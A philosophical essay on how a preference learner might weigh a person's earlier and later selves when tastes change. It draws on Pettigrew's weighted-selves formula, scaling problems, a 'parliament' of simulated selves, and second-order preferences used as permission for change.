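Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it, depending on the time from which we judge. Suppose Clara is eighteen and wants to be an engineer, but the one factory in her town employs women only as typists. If she stays, she will come to like typing and lose all interest in engineering. If she leaves to study, she will become an engineer and love it.

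| | Typist's life | Engineer's life |
|---|---|---|
| Typist's ratings | 6 | 1 |
| Engineer's ratings | 2 | 9 |

If Clara stays, then by forty typing will suit her much better than engineering would, so what she has come to want will be good for her. Terlazzo thinks a transformative experience can make what someone comes to want good for them, even when the new preference is worrying. At eighteen, though, Clara could still undergo a different transformation that may leave her better off, so at that age the prospect of coming to prefer typing is objectionable. Terlazzo argues that both judgements hold on the most widely defended accounts of well-being, so accepting one doesn't require rejecting the other.

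In the grid, the judgement about Clara at forty compares the two numbers in the typist's row, 6 and 1. The judgement about her prospects at eighteen can use the own-life comparison, which puts the engineer's 9 above the typist's 6. So a friend who meets Clara at forty has no reason to press her to retrain, while a friend who meets her at eighteen should help her become an engineer. Her contentment at forty does not excuse the factory for depriving her of something better.

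The two judgements are harder to keep apart if the town shapes Clara's tastes more thoroughly. Suppose she would come to love typing and rate it at 10. The own-life comparison would then favour staying, and any objection would have to rest on something else, such as the worth of engineering or what Clara wants at eighteen. Bykvist's grid has no row for Clara at eighteen, because he gives each self one set of attitudes for life and leaves conflicts between attitudes at different times to other work. The coffee example also needs a row for an earlier self, because the woman rates the same life differently when she winces at the early cups and when she enjoys the later ones.

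## Weighing earlier and later selves against each other

The woman who winces at her first cups and the woman who enjoys the later ones have to share one life, so it seems fair to give each of them a say in judging it. Suppose the earlier self rates a life with coffee at −3, the later self rates it at 2, and a life without coffee is worth 0 to her at any age. If the later self has a share v of the total weight and the earlier self has the rest, the life with coffee is worth

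−3(1 − v) + 2v = 5v − 3

This is above 0 only if v is more than 0.6, so with equal shares she should stick to water.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, builds a general theory of choice on this idea. He had spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, and part of the difficulty was that parenthood would probably change what he valued. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of the group. The group's utility for a possible life s is a weighted average:

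U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

U₁ to Uₙ are the ratings that the person's successive selves in that life give it, and the weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If she isn't sure which life an option will lead to, she multiplies each U(s) by the probability of s given that option and adds up the results. She uses only her present beliefs for the probabilities. All her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if she relies on her best current estimate. They could complain if she relied only on her current tastes.

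As in Bykvist's own-life comparison, each self rates only lives she leads. Unlike that comparison, the formula allows a person's tastes to change partway through a life and gives some of the weight to the self who has to make the choice.

Pettigrew defends averaging on the grounds that a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's view than it has to be. Suppose one self rates two options 1 and 0, and another rates them 0 and 1. If we plot these ratings as points on a graph, a compromise of 0 and 0 is 1 away from each self's ratings. A compromise of 0.5 and 0.5 is only about 0.71 away from each, so neither self has a reason to prefer the first. In general, any compromise that isn't a weighted average has an alternative that is closer to every self's ratings. This supports averaging, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

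### Why the weights might be unequal

Equal weights, like the own-life comparison, would favor changing one's values to suit one's surroundings. Suppose a woman in an oppressive country can either campaign for reform or train herself to approve of the regime. If she campaigns, things improve slightly and her past, present and future selves each rate the result 3. If she adapts, her past and present selves rate her life 2, but her future self rates it 6. The averages are 3 for campaigning and about 3.3 for adapting, so under equal weights she should adapt.

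Pettigrew finds this intolerable. She could ignore any self who approves of oppression, but he thinks milder cases would still be a problem, because we accuse people of selling out even when their new values are harmless. He also worries about alienation, because a woman of twenty may share few memories or values with herself at seventy, and advice that counted both selves equally could seem to her like a stranger's.

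He therefore suggests, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that she give more weight to the selves more closely connected to her present self. Shared memories and beliefs strengthen the connection, so next year's self usually counts for more than those in the distant future. Shared values also strengthen it. A past self can also deserve some weight for sacrifices that benefit the present self, although Brandt thought it strange to decide anything by what one wanted ten years ago.

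In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values some independence at work, so her past and present selves rate police work 2 and conservation 6. But police training tends to make people value conformity more, and after it she would rate police work 18. If her future self has weight w, police work is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w, which is more than 6 when w is above a quarter. If Aneri feels remote enough from that future self to give her less weight than this, conservation is worth more, even though she would come to rate police work three times as high as she would have rated conservation.

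Giving less weight to selves with different values causes a problem for defining informed preferences. The later coffee drinker differs from her earlier self because she has acquired a taste for coffee, and the formula would discount her opinion of coffee for that reason. Their agreement about nearly everything else wouldn't help much, because Pettigrew compares selves only on the outcomes that matter to the decision. We let the imagined person try things partly to correct a bias towards the life she already has, and this weighting brings some of that bias back.

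Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses two pension savers to test how much weight present and future values should get. Fernando can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but he knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to values close to his present ones, he should make the promise, which seems right. Fernanda wants the portraits now but will favour charity when she retires, so by the same reasoning she should commit the money to portraits. But Burri thinks it at least reasonable for her to give her retired self more weight, because that self has better values.

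The formula allows this too, since its weights only have to add up to 1. Burri concludes that the formula offers limited practical guidance, though she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. Pettigrew accepts that rationality places few constraints on the weights, and presents connectedness as something to consider when setting them.

He hopes that weighting selves by closeness of values will at least stop an extreme future self from getting its way through the strength of its desires, because its weight should shrink as those desires get stronger. This works only if the weight shrinks fast enough. If the retired Fernando came to care twice as much about portraits and lost only a third of his weight, he would have more influence than before.

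Weights that favour the present self also change as time passes, and so do the choices they recommend, which someone could exploit. Pettigrew imagines that he prefers a ticket for one musical when asked in the morning and a ticket for another when asked in the afternoon, and that he pays a little each time to get the one he prefers. He ends up with a ticket he could have had for nothing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed takes this kind of loss as a sign of irrationality. Pettigrew replies that the loss arises only from a particular series of offers, which he may never get, and that no fixed preference would serve both his morning and his afternoon self better in every situation. This is a good answer for someone buying theatre tickets, but it is less reassuring if whoever makes the offers can predict how the buyer's tastes will change.

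The average across a person's earlier and later selves can also depend on how finely she describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, all his selves rate adopting a girl called Sophie at 2 and not adopting her at 1. But his later selves would come to care whether Sophie was an introvert or an extrovert, and would sometimes be wrong about which she was. If he lists those outcomes separately and averages the ratings for each, adopting is worth 0, so he should not adopt. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe every outcome in enough detail that no further detail would matter to any of his selves. That is hard for someone who doesn't yet know what they will care about.

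### Putting two selves on one scale

These weights are meaningful only if the selves' ratings are on the same scale. We usually measure one person's utilities with gambles. We assign 0 to her worst outcome and 1 to her best. If she is indifferent between having tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, tea has a utility of 0.7 for her. We could equally have used 0 and 100, just as we can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

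An average of two selves depends on these labels, just as the own-life comparison depended on the size of city Anna's units. If we double the later coffee drinker's ratings, the life with coffee is worth −3(1 − v) + 4v, and the average favors coffee once she has more than about 43% of the weight, instead of 60%.

We could try to remove this freedom by giving every self the same spread of ratings. Suppose a woman must choose between A, B and C, and her earlier self has a weight of 0.52 and her later self 0.48. Range scaling sets each self's worst option at 0 and her best at 1. We could instead divide each self's ratings by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The standard deviation is about 0.471 for the earlier self and 0.408 for the later one.

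| Option | Earlier self | Later self | Weighted total, scaled by range | Weighted total, scaled by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

A wins under scaling by range and B wins under scaling by standard deviation, even though each self's ratings and weight are the same in both cases. Scaling by standard deviation favors the later self because she rates C halfway between A and B, which gives her ratings a smaller standard deviation. Dividing by that smaller number stretches her ratings more.

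If we take C off the list, both selves have the same standard deviation and A wins again, by 1.04 to 0.96. So whether C is on the list determines which of the other two wins, even though neither self likes C best. Range scaling has a similar fault. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, which the earlier self would rate −1 and the later self 0. To fit the earlier self's ratings between 0 and 1, we have to raise her rating of B from 0 to 0.5. B then beats A by 0.74 to 0.52, so the earlier self's favorite loses because the list now includes something she would hate.

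Pettigrew makes the same objection to range scaling with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes the bottom of his scale and pushes up everything above it, so his lemon ice cream seems to become more valuable, even though imagining something worse doesn't make the ice cream any better.

A better method would use evidence about how strongly each self feels. Harsanyi proposed relying on a judge who can put herself in different people's places. She might say whether she would rather be the earlier self with A or the later self with B, and her answers would put both selves' preferences on one scale. But she would need to take up both points of view accurately and, as with the amnesia model, this is hard when experience changes the judge.

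We could instead look for things that both selves value equally and use them to put the selves' ratings on the same scale. Aneri probably likes chocolate ice cream as much after police training as before, but Pettigrew points out that the formula rates whole lives. Once she loves police work, she values every life as an officer more, including those with chocolate ice cream. The difference the ice cream makes to a life may stay the same, which would give both selves the same unit but not the same zero. We could still add 5 to all the police officer's ratings without changing her preferences or her unit, and the police career would look better because her police officer self exists only in that career.

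Pettigrew's solution, which he calls matching intervals, is to compare how much someone's liking for one thing has changed with how much more she used to like one thing than another. Aneri used to rate police work at 2 and conservation at 6. If she judges that her liking for police work has since grown by four times that gap, her new rating for it is 2 + 16 = 18. A second judgement of this kind, about another outcome, fixes the rest of her new scale. This seems better than the statistical methods, because adding an option to the list doesn't change the result. But she has to remember accurately how much she used to care, and when she is choosing a career she can only guess what her later self would say.

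### A parliament of selves

Selves could also bargain with one another. In crazy88's essay, Muehlhauser and Williamson borrow the idea of a parliament from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths of development. It would give some of them seats, and these members would trade with one another and vote on what the actual person should do.

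Trading votes lets members who care a lot about an issue get more of what they want. Suppose Anna, who must choose between her devout village and the capital, has a parliament of three. One member stayed in the village, one moved to the capital and one settled in a small town. The villager wants the actual Anna to come home for every religious festival, and the city member wants her to spend her winters near a theatre. Each proposal is worth 5 to the member who wants it and −1 to each of the others, so each would lose by two votes to one. If the villager and the city member agree to support each other's proposals, both proposals pass and the two members each gain 4.

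Neither of them had to compare her 5 with the other's, so the bargain needs no common scale. But the member from the small town has lost 2, and we can't say whether the bargain was good for Anna overall without comparing that loss with the other members' gains. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being, but within a single life.

They claim that the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections to the idealized judge. It gives the "too many voices" a way to reach a decision. And because no member lives several lives and then remembers them all, none faces the shock of sudden recall or risks being driven mad by it. The fourth objection still has some force, since members used to a far better existence might vote that the actual Anna would be better off dead.

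The parliament avoids the problem with amnesia because it doesn't need a judge who has experienced everything. But the villager has never been to the theatre, so she may trade away her vote on it for too little. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that this might undermine a definition of what is good for Anna, though not necessarily a procedure for finding it out. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. This modest claim is plausible as long as the parliaments include the right members.

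Choosing the members is the hardest part. Muehlhauser and Williamson worry that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a parliament drawn at random would be insane. It is easy to justify excluding those members, but harder to justify excluding ones who are merely devout, cynical or very easily pleased, since that would settle some of the questions the parliament was meant to decide.

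Even a parliament of sensible Annas could be unfair, because the number of seats each path gets depends on how we divide the paths. If we count the capital and the village as one path each, they get one seat each, but if we divide life in the capital into Anna the translator, Anna the teacher and Anna the doctor, the capital gets three. We could allot seats by how likely each path is, but that depends partly on Anna's decision, which the parliament is meant to inform. Seats, like the weights in Pettigrew's formula, set how much each self counts, and someone still has to choose them.

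### Selves who exist only if she acquires the taste

Fernando will retire whether or not he promises money to charity, so it is fair to consider his retired self's preferences. But the woman who loves coffee will exist only if her earlier self drinks the twenty cups, so it isn't obvious that her preferences should count at all in deciding whether to drink them.

One reason to leave her out is that nobody is deprived if she never exists. A coffee lover who can't get coffee is frustrated, but a woman who never acquires the taste doesn't miss it. Another reason is that her approval is a product of the change we are trying to judge. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a version of this worry that L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about government nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether people judge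 it to be good for them, but they may approve of it afterwards only because it changed their values.

The best reason to include the later self is that she will have to live with the results. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two set menus. The first comes with a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and he is served the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes him hate both, the sorbet slightly more, and he is served the ice cream. He would prefer the ice cream after either pill, yet he should obviously choose the first menu, because he will love what he eats. If he ignored the selves that the pills create, he would have no reason to care whether he loved or hated his dessert.

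We might count the selves a new taste would create only when they would be unhappy, but this would count against acquiring almost any taste, and against falling in love, because almost all of these bring some disappointment. The rule fits the thought that people who never exist miss nothing. It implies that a drug that leaves someone with a miserable craving is bad, but that the pleasure of a new taste is no reason to acquire it. If the woman learns to like coffee, she will occasionally find the café closed, and if only her bad mornings count, she should avoid coffee even if learning to like it would be painless.

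Pettigrew gives these selves a say only about the lives in which they exist. He tests this on the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. But she would be just as glad of the other child if she waited. Her later ratings of the two lives are therefore equal, and her present preference for waiting decides the matter, so being glad of a choice afterwards is not enough to justify it.

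This restriction changes the result for A, B and C, where both selves rated every option. Suppose that choosing B gives the woman her later tastes, while choosing A leaves her tastes as they are. The ratings of the self who prefers B then don't count toward A's value. In the life with A, the woman rates A at 1 both now and later, so A is worth 1. In the life with B, her present self rates B at 0 and her later self rates it at 1, so B is worth 0.48. If we convert the ratings to standard-deviation units, A still scores higher, at 2.12 to 1.18. B would score higher only if her later self enjoyed it more than twice as much as her present self enjoys A.

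## Using people's preferences about which tastes to acquire

The woman who may learn to like coffee can have an opinion about whether she wants to become a coffee drinker, but the rules for weighing her earlier and later selves don't use that opinion directly. A value learner could ask her before the first cup and use her answer to decide whether to offer her the other nineteen. She has to drink coffee to judge its taste, but she can say something about the change in her tastes before going through it.

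### Wanting to want something

Second-order preferences are preferences about preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made them famous in 1971 with the example of an unwilling drug addict, who wants the drug but also wants to stop wanting it. A happier example is Daniel, who falls asleep at the opera and prefers to spend a free evening at home, but wishes he loved opera and preferred to go.

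People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university philosophy page, describes Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats addicts. She might want to crave drugs because it would help her understand her patients, without wanting to take any. Frankfurt calls this kind of wish a second-order volition only when the person also wants the desire to lead to action. Daniel has a second-order volition, since he wants to love opera and to go because he loves it. A helper who missed the distinction could badly harm the psychologist.

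In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which he takes to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. For Lewis, valuing something is desiring to desire it, so an unwilling addict desires the drug but doesn't value it. On this account, Daniel already values opera, although he doesn't enjoy it.

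Everyday choices reveal little about these wishes. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, imagines two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes equally and would order the same dinner from any menu. One would exchange his taste for fine dining for a taste for music if he could hear enough of it, and the other would not. In Voorhoeve's terms, a person's limited preferences rank situations with tastes held fixed, while their extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and a set of tastes. The gourmands have the same limited preferences but different extended ones, so a learner that watched them eat for a year would fit the same reward function to both.

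Voorhoeve argues that extended preferences matter because commitment depends on them. A good friend enjoys another person's company and is also prepared to take steps to keep her affection alive. Someone who ranked possible tastes only by how easy they were to satisfy couldn't be committed to a friend or a cause, since he would give either up whenever he could form an easier attachment. This explains part of what is disturbing about Forrester's operation, which makes a woman want everything that happens, so that she is content with her life but no longer cares which life she is content with.

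### Why Daniel wants to like opera

Daniel may want to love opera because the partners at his firm do. A modified version of Chapman and Gneezy's magic button can test this. Suppose the button gives him the partners' good opinion without making him love opera. If he presses it and skips the opera, he wanted the status, and a helper could probably find him a quicker way to get it.

Or he may want to love opera for its own sake. He has seen his sister come out of *Tosca* shaken and happy, and he thinks he is missing something. The partners' good opinion wouldn't make up for missing it.

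He may also be curious about what he would become. L. A. Paul thinks people should make transformative choices on this basis. In Paul (2019), the example is a chance to become a vampire. You can only know what that is like once you are one, so you can't compare the two lives by imagining them. Paul's solution, as Strohmaier and Messerli set it out, is to ask whether you want to find out. Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent fruit, can't predict how it will taste to her, but she can decide whether she wants to discover it. Paul calls the value of finding out revelatory value. People can ask the same question about becoming a parent, which includes discovering what they will come to care about.

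We could tell whether Daniel is curious about opera or wants to acquire the taste itself by how he would react to failure. Suppose he sat through twenty operas and learned that he would never like them. He would be disappointed if he had wanted to share his sister's pleasure, but if he had only been curious, he would have found out what he wanted to know.

Revelation gives limited guidance, because almost any drastic change reveals something. Curiosity about one's future self is as good a reason for entering a monastery as for having a child. Paul makes exceptions for clearly terrible outcomes, such as an amputation without anaesthetic. Strohmaier and Messerli see a further tension in her view. Paul wants transformative choices to be authentic, and she ties authenticity to imagining the outcomes from the inside. People who choose for the sake of revelation don't do this, so their choices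 aren't authentic by her own standard. It seems easier to relax the standard than to give up choosing for revelation, since a person can take responsibility for choosing an outcome she can't imagine if she knows that she can't imagine it.

The wish for revelation can also change. Strohmaier and Messerli mention someone who is eager to discover what parenthood is like but, once she is a parent, cares little about having discovered it. Paul answers that she should still choose parenthood if she wants to discover how her preferences will change, whatever the change is. Taken literally, this wish would allow a helper to do almost anything to her, so the helper should at least find out which changes she has in mind.

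Daniel's reason may be harder to classify, because he may only half understand it. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people in this position. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because he wants to come to love classical music. He can't yet say what is so good about it, since he is taking the class to learn that. Until he can, he uses other incentives, such as promising himself chocolate if he stays awake through the symphony. Callard calls reasons like his proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a better reason he will grasp only later, and that he knows his present version falls short. She contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person understands the goal from the start, like a student who only wants a good grade.

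On Callard's view, the later self is the better judge because he sees clearly what the earlier self was trying to see. That fits opera well. If Daniel aspires to love opera, a helper could check after a year whether he can say more about what he is looking for in it, such as why one soprano moves him and another doesn't. But a recruit to a cult also starts with half-understood reasons and can explain them fluently a year later. His fluency shows that he has learned to see things as the other members do, and they may all be wrong.

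### Asking before and after

A learner that takes second-order preferences seriously could proceed like this:

1. Before the person tries the thing, ask whether she wants to come to like it, and why.
2. Ask separately what she would put up with to get there. Daniel may want to love opera but not want to sit through forty of them.
3. If she agrees, let her try it for as long as the taste usually takes to form.
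4. Once the taste has settled, ask whether she is glad to have it. This isn't the same as asking whether she likes the thing, because plenty of smokers enjoy cigarettes and wish they didn't.
5. Compare the later answer with a record of the earlier one, since her memory of what she used to want may have changed too.

The two answers sort people into four groups.

| | Glad of the taste afterwards | Regrets it afterwards |
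|---|---|---|
| **Wanted it beforehand** | Daniel learns to love opera | Ruth becomes a wine expert |
| **Didn't want it beforehand** | A painter becomes a keen banker | Karim can't stop gambling |

Daniel goes to an opera every month for two years. By the end he is queuing for returned tickets, and he is delighted with the change. The learner can treat his love of opera as fully his own, like any taste he grew up with. His earlier wish to acquire the taste and his later approval of it both support helping him see more opera, but they don't show that he would also like someone to interest him in ballet.

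Ruth wanted to become a wine expert and spent three years on courses. She can now taste every fault in the wine her friends serve, and she misses enjoying it. The helper who found her the courses had good reason to do what she asked. But her regret shows that she was badly informed, because she had pictured the pleasure of great wine without thinking about losing the pleasure of ordinary wine. The learner should stop sending her tasting notes and mention this loss to the next person who wants to become an expert.

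The painter never wanted to care about money. He takes a temporary job at a bank, finds the work absorbing, and after five years is glad that he changed. The learner should now help him with the life he has, rather than keep nudging him back to painting to satisfy a wish he no longer holds. But his gladness doesn't justify steering other painters into bank jobs, because he acquired it together with the new taste.

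Some people in the painter's group had no opinion beforehand about acquiring the taste. For example, a father may come to love football because his daughter plays, without ever having wondered whether he wanted to. A learner should record whether a person had no wish either way or wished not to have the taste.

Karim had seen what gambling did to his uncle and wanted nothing to do with it. Then an app on his phone kept offering him free spins, and now he plays every night and hates that he does. A system learning his preferences should infer that he has a craving he wants to lose, and help him block the app, even though his choices alone would suggest that he loves slot machines. Because the craving still affects how he feels, it may need to help him taper off instead of stopping at once.

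### What the two answers are worth

Regret is usually stronger evidence than gladness about whether a new taste improved someone's life, because most people who acquire new values approve of having done so. Suppose that 95% of people who acquire a taste that improves their lives are glad of it, and so are 90% of people whose lives it makes worse. If a taste is equally likely to improve or worsen a life, learning that someone is glad of it raises the probability that it improved her life from 50% to about 51%, while learning that she regrets it lowers the probability to about 33%. These figures are invented, but regret will be the stronger evidence whenever acquiring a taste tends to make people approve of having it.

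Even regret can be misleading. A man who loved novels and then joined a strict church may regret ever learning to love them. His regret might come from seeing that he had wasted his time, or only from his newer values.

The answer people give before they acquire a taste doesn't have this fault, but it may be uninformed. Daniel's idea of loving opera comes mostly from the look on his sister's face. A helper can tell him what tickets cost and how many beginners give up, but it can't give him the full imaginative acquaintance that Lewis's ideal conditions require. Sidgwick's ideal judge was hard to construct for the same reason.

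Still, people often know more about whether they want a taste than about the taste itself. Much of a taste's value depends on how it affects the rest of a person's life, and people can see those effects without having the taste themselves. The woman can see how her colleagues behave before their first coffee. Ruth could have learned about the effects of her taste by having dinner with a wine expert. A man whose father drank knows a lot about becoming a drinker, even if he has never tried whisky.

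Another objection, which Gary Watson raised against Frankfurt in 1975, is that second-order preferences are only more preferences. If we doubt whether Daniel's love of staying at home deserves authority, we can also doubt whether his wish to love opera does. We could ask whether he wants to have that wish, but the same question would arise about his answer.

Frankfurt thought that a person who identifies decisively with a desire has settled these further questions in advance, and few of us have a fourth-order preference about anything. The difficulty arises when the levels conflict. Imagine a man who loves dancing, wishes he didn't because his family taught him that it was shameful, and also wishes he could stop feeling ashamed. If we sided with his second-order preference, we would be helping him lose his love of dancing because his family disapproved of it. Siding with his third-order preference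 seems right, but only because we know where the shame came from. If he loved gambling instead, and wanted to stop feeling ashamed because a friend teased him about it, we would side with his second-order preference. So a learner needs to ask why a person has a preference, whatever its level.

### The artist and the banker

Voorhoeve thinks that preferences about preferences are a problem for measuring welfare by how well a person's preferences are satisfied. In his example, which is similar to the painter's case, a struggling artist rates combinations of career and values on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The best is succeeding as an artist with an artist's values, and the worst is struggling as an artist with a banker's values. The artist is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best combination and a 20% chance of the worst, so his present life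 scores 0.8. He gives becoming a rich banker with a banker's values only 0.3, because he thinks a life devoted to art is superior. But if he became that banker, he would rate the same life 1.

Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced or manipulated the man, and that neither outlook regards such a change as good or bad in itself. If we measure his welfare at each time by the values he has at that time, becoming a banker raises it from 0.8 to 1. This approach gives no weight to the artist's wish to go on caring about art, unless continuing to care would leave him better satisfied. If we use the artist's values throughout, we respect that wish, but we also have to say that the banker is badly off, though he is delighted, and that changing him back would do him good, though he would hate the idea.

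A compromise has some of both faults. Suppose the man held an artist's values for thirty years and has now held a banker's for ten, and we weight each outlook by how long he has held it. By that measure, evening classes to revive his taste for art could improve his welfare even if he now sees no point in them. Pettigrew's formula could avoid this result by giving his present self more weight, but it would then do less to protect the artist from a future he dreads.

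Voorhoeve notes that an ordinary change of taste doesn't cause the problem. Suppose a woman who cares only about pleasure books a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, and by her birthday she prefers steak. Her limited preferences have changed, but her extended preferences still rank every combination of meal and taste by how much pleasure it gives, so we can use them to compare all four combinations. Learning to like coffee is probably similar for most people. Anna's case is different because if the young woman from the devout village lost her faith, she would also change which person she wanted to be.

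Voorhoeve's alternative is a public list of goods that people with different outlooks can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main endeavours. The list also includes the means of keeping or developing the tastes one wants to have. He intends it for governments comparing their citizens, and it suits that use. It would give a learner some sensible defaults, but it gives no guidance on whether to pour the coffee or steer a painter towards a job at a bank.

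The dilemma is less serious if we use the two outlooks for different decisions. The artist's wish bears directly on whether a helper should bring about the change. Once the man has become a banker, his new values bear on how the helper should treat him. Neither decision requires a single measure of how well his whole life has gone. An economist or a government may still need one, and Voorhoeve seems right that preferences alone won't provide it.

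### A route the person could accept

An adviser who knows that Daniel would love opera still has to consider how he could come to love it. If Daniel woke up longing for Wagner, with no connection to anything he had wanted before, the change in his mind would be alarming. A reasonable adviser wouldn't wish that on him, except perhaps to prevent a disaster. Shemmer therefore requires the adviser in Railton's formula to have a rational route to offer, meaning a justification that Daniel, or someone he has reason to trust, could see.

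Facts that serve an existing goal, such as the fact that a glass contains bleach, pass this test easily. Shemmer's harder case is a man in the mood for an action film who goes to the latest Bond film and has a terrible time. His informed self knows that a drama would have suited him much better. But Shemmer argues that nothing the man could have learned beforehand would have justified changing his mind, because he wanted a good action film and this was one. The informed self's experience caused a new preference without giving the man a reason to share it. Shemmer concludes that the only coherent reading of Railton's formula can't explain why the drama would have been better for him.

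Shemmer argues that a theory meant to explain what enjoyment and well-being are can't assume a desire for them at the start, so it can't appeal to the man's wish to enjoy his evening. That objection is fair against a definition of well-being, but a value learner isn't trying to define well-being and can use whatever wishes people have. Daniel's wish to love opera gives the adviser the connection Shemmer asks for. If a good guide and a dozen evenings at the opera usually lead people to love it, Daniel has a reason to try them.

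Shemmer also argues that nobody could verify, even in principle, that the informed self's delight feels like one the actual person has had before. Requiring such verification seems too strict. People follow a friend's restaurant advice because her last few suggestions were good, without checking whether she experiences the food the same way they do.

The objection is much stronger when the person has no wish to change. Shemmer imagines a bigot whose informed self has spent two weeks on an island with a gay man and come back respecting gay people and wanting to move to San Francisco. Most of us think the actual bigot would be happier if he changed in the same way. But he would assume that his informed self had gone mad, and he has no goal the adviser could appeal to. A learner guided by his second-order preferences would leave him as he is. Following those preferences may well be the right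 limit on what a machine should do to his mind, even though it gives the wrong answer about what would be good for him.

### Choosing an outlook step by step

Economists have modelled what happens when people choose their own values. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. In choosing a worldview for the next period, a person gives some weight to how she would judge her life under the new one and some to how she judges it now:

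(1 − λ) × U(new worldview, action) + λ × U(current worldview, action)

U is how highly a person with that worldview rates the action, and λ is the weight on her current worldview. If λ is 1, she judges every future by her present values, and if it is 0, she uses something like Bykvist's own-life comparison. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that sets these weights "mindset flexibility."

Suppose a lawyer can stay at a big firm or move to a village practice. With her current, ambitious outlook, she rates the firm 5 and the village 1. With an easygoing outlook, she would rate the firm 4 and the village 9. Staying as she is scores 5. Becoming easygoing and moving scores 9(1 − λ) + λ, where λ is the weight on her current ratings. This is above 5 only if λ is below 0.5. If λ is 0.6, the change scores 4.2, so she refuses it.

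She could also acquire a third outlook, in which she is more relaxed but still fond of the firm, and would rate the firm 6 and the village 5. Relaxing while staying at the firm scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4, so she does it. Once she has relaxed, she rates her life 6, and becoming easygoing and moving scores 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6, so she moves to the village. She approves each step, although at the start she would have rejected making the whole change at once.

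The lawyer assumes at each step that she won't change again. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that such a person can't keep cycling through the same changes, because each change takes her to a life she will rate higher than she rated the one she left. They also show that an intermediate worldview can have this effect on people who foresee all their later changes, though such people may move in smaller steps.

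Another of their results comes from a model with two worldviews, one of which would make a person happier whatever she did. Anyone who gives that worldview any weight eventually adopts it completely. If she is strongly attached to her old values, her outlook shifts gradually while she goes on acting as before, and she changes what she does only at the end. The model describes how people might behave, not how they should, and the process would lead many of them towards whichever outlook was easiest to satisfy.

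A learner that asked for the lawyer's consent one step at a time could therefore lead her to acquire tastes she never wanted, even though she agreed to each step. It should also ask her, before she takes the first step, whether she wants the tastes she is likely to end up with.

### Wanting to be free to change

Some second-order preferences cover a whole class of changes rather than particular ones. Armstrong's *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives two examples, which he calls meta-preferences: wanting variety, and wanting to be able to follow one's different tastes at different times.

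If the coffee drinker has the second of these wishes, much of the conflict between her earlier and later selves disappears, because her earlier self dislikes coffee but is happy to let her later self decide what to drink. No single new taste could satisfy a wish for variety, though, so a learner that served her the same excellent drink every day would have inferred her preference incorrectly.

A commenter on the post suggests an even looser wish, to be able to follow one's "illegible whims", and thinks this wish is common and strong. The commenter also expects a good deal of real inconsistency among such wishes. A man may want to act on every whim and also want to finish training for a marathon. Few people who say they want to follow their changing tastes mean to include a craving for heroin or Karim's slot machines. A helper can ask about exceptions, but people won't think of them all, and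 the stepping-stone problem applies fully to anyone who has approved every change in advance.

### A permission more than a target

A learner should not act on most second-order preferences, which are people's wishes to have different tastes. Wishing takes no effort, and people wish they liked running, Proust or raw kale without wanting anyone to do much about it. A learner that pursued every such wish would exhaust the people it was trying to help. Some of the wishes also come from shame, as the dancer's did, and others rest on a fantasy of what having the taste would be like.

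These preferences work better as permission. Daniel's wish entitles a helper to suggest an opera, while the painter's and Karim's wishes give the helper a reason not to start. To count as permission, a wish must really be the person's own and reasonably well informed, but it needn't be right about what would be good for her. She can also withdraw permission, as Ruth would. Small experiments that are unlikely to change anyone, such as tasting a spoonful of ice cream, hardly need permission.

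The drawback of this approach is its caution. Anna's upbringing has taught her not to want the outlook she would acquire in the capital, so a helper that waited for her to want it might wait forever, and the bigot's views would not change. Children can't give this sort of permission, because a five-year-old has no wish to acquire an adult's tastes, yet someone has to bring him up. For adults, the caution seems worthwhile when the helper is a machine that talks to millions of people, because it could do a lot of damage by changing people against their wishes for their own good.

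Second-order preferences can also break ties. Faith, the pilot in Dorsey's example, would be equally content as an astronaut or, after the pill, as a pilot. If she wants to keep wanting to reach space, that is reason enough to take the tests, even if the pill would not make her worse off. But using second-order preferences only to break ties would give them too little weight in the case of Voorhoeve's artist. His two lives score 0.8 and 1, so his wish to remain an artist would not count.

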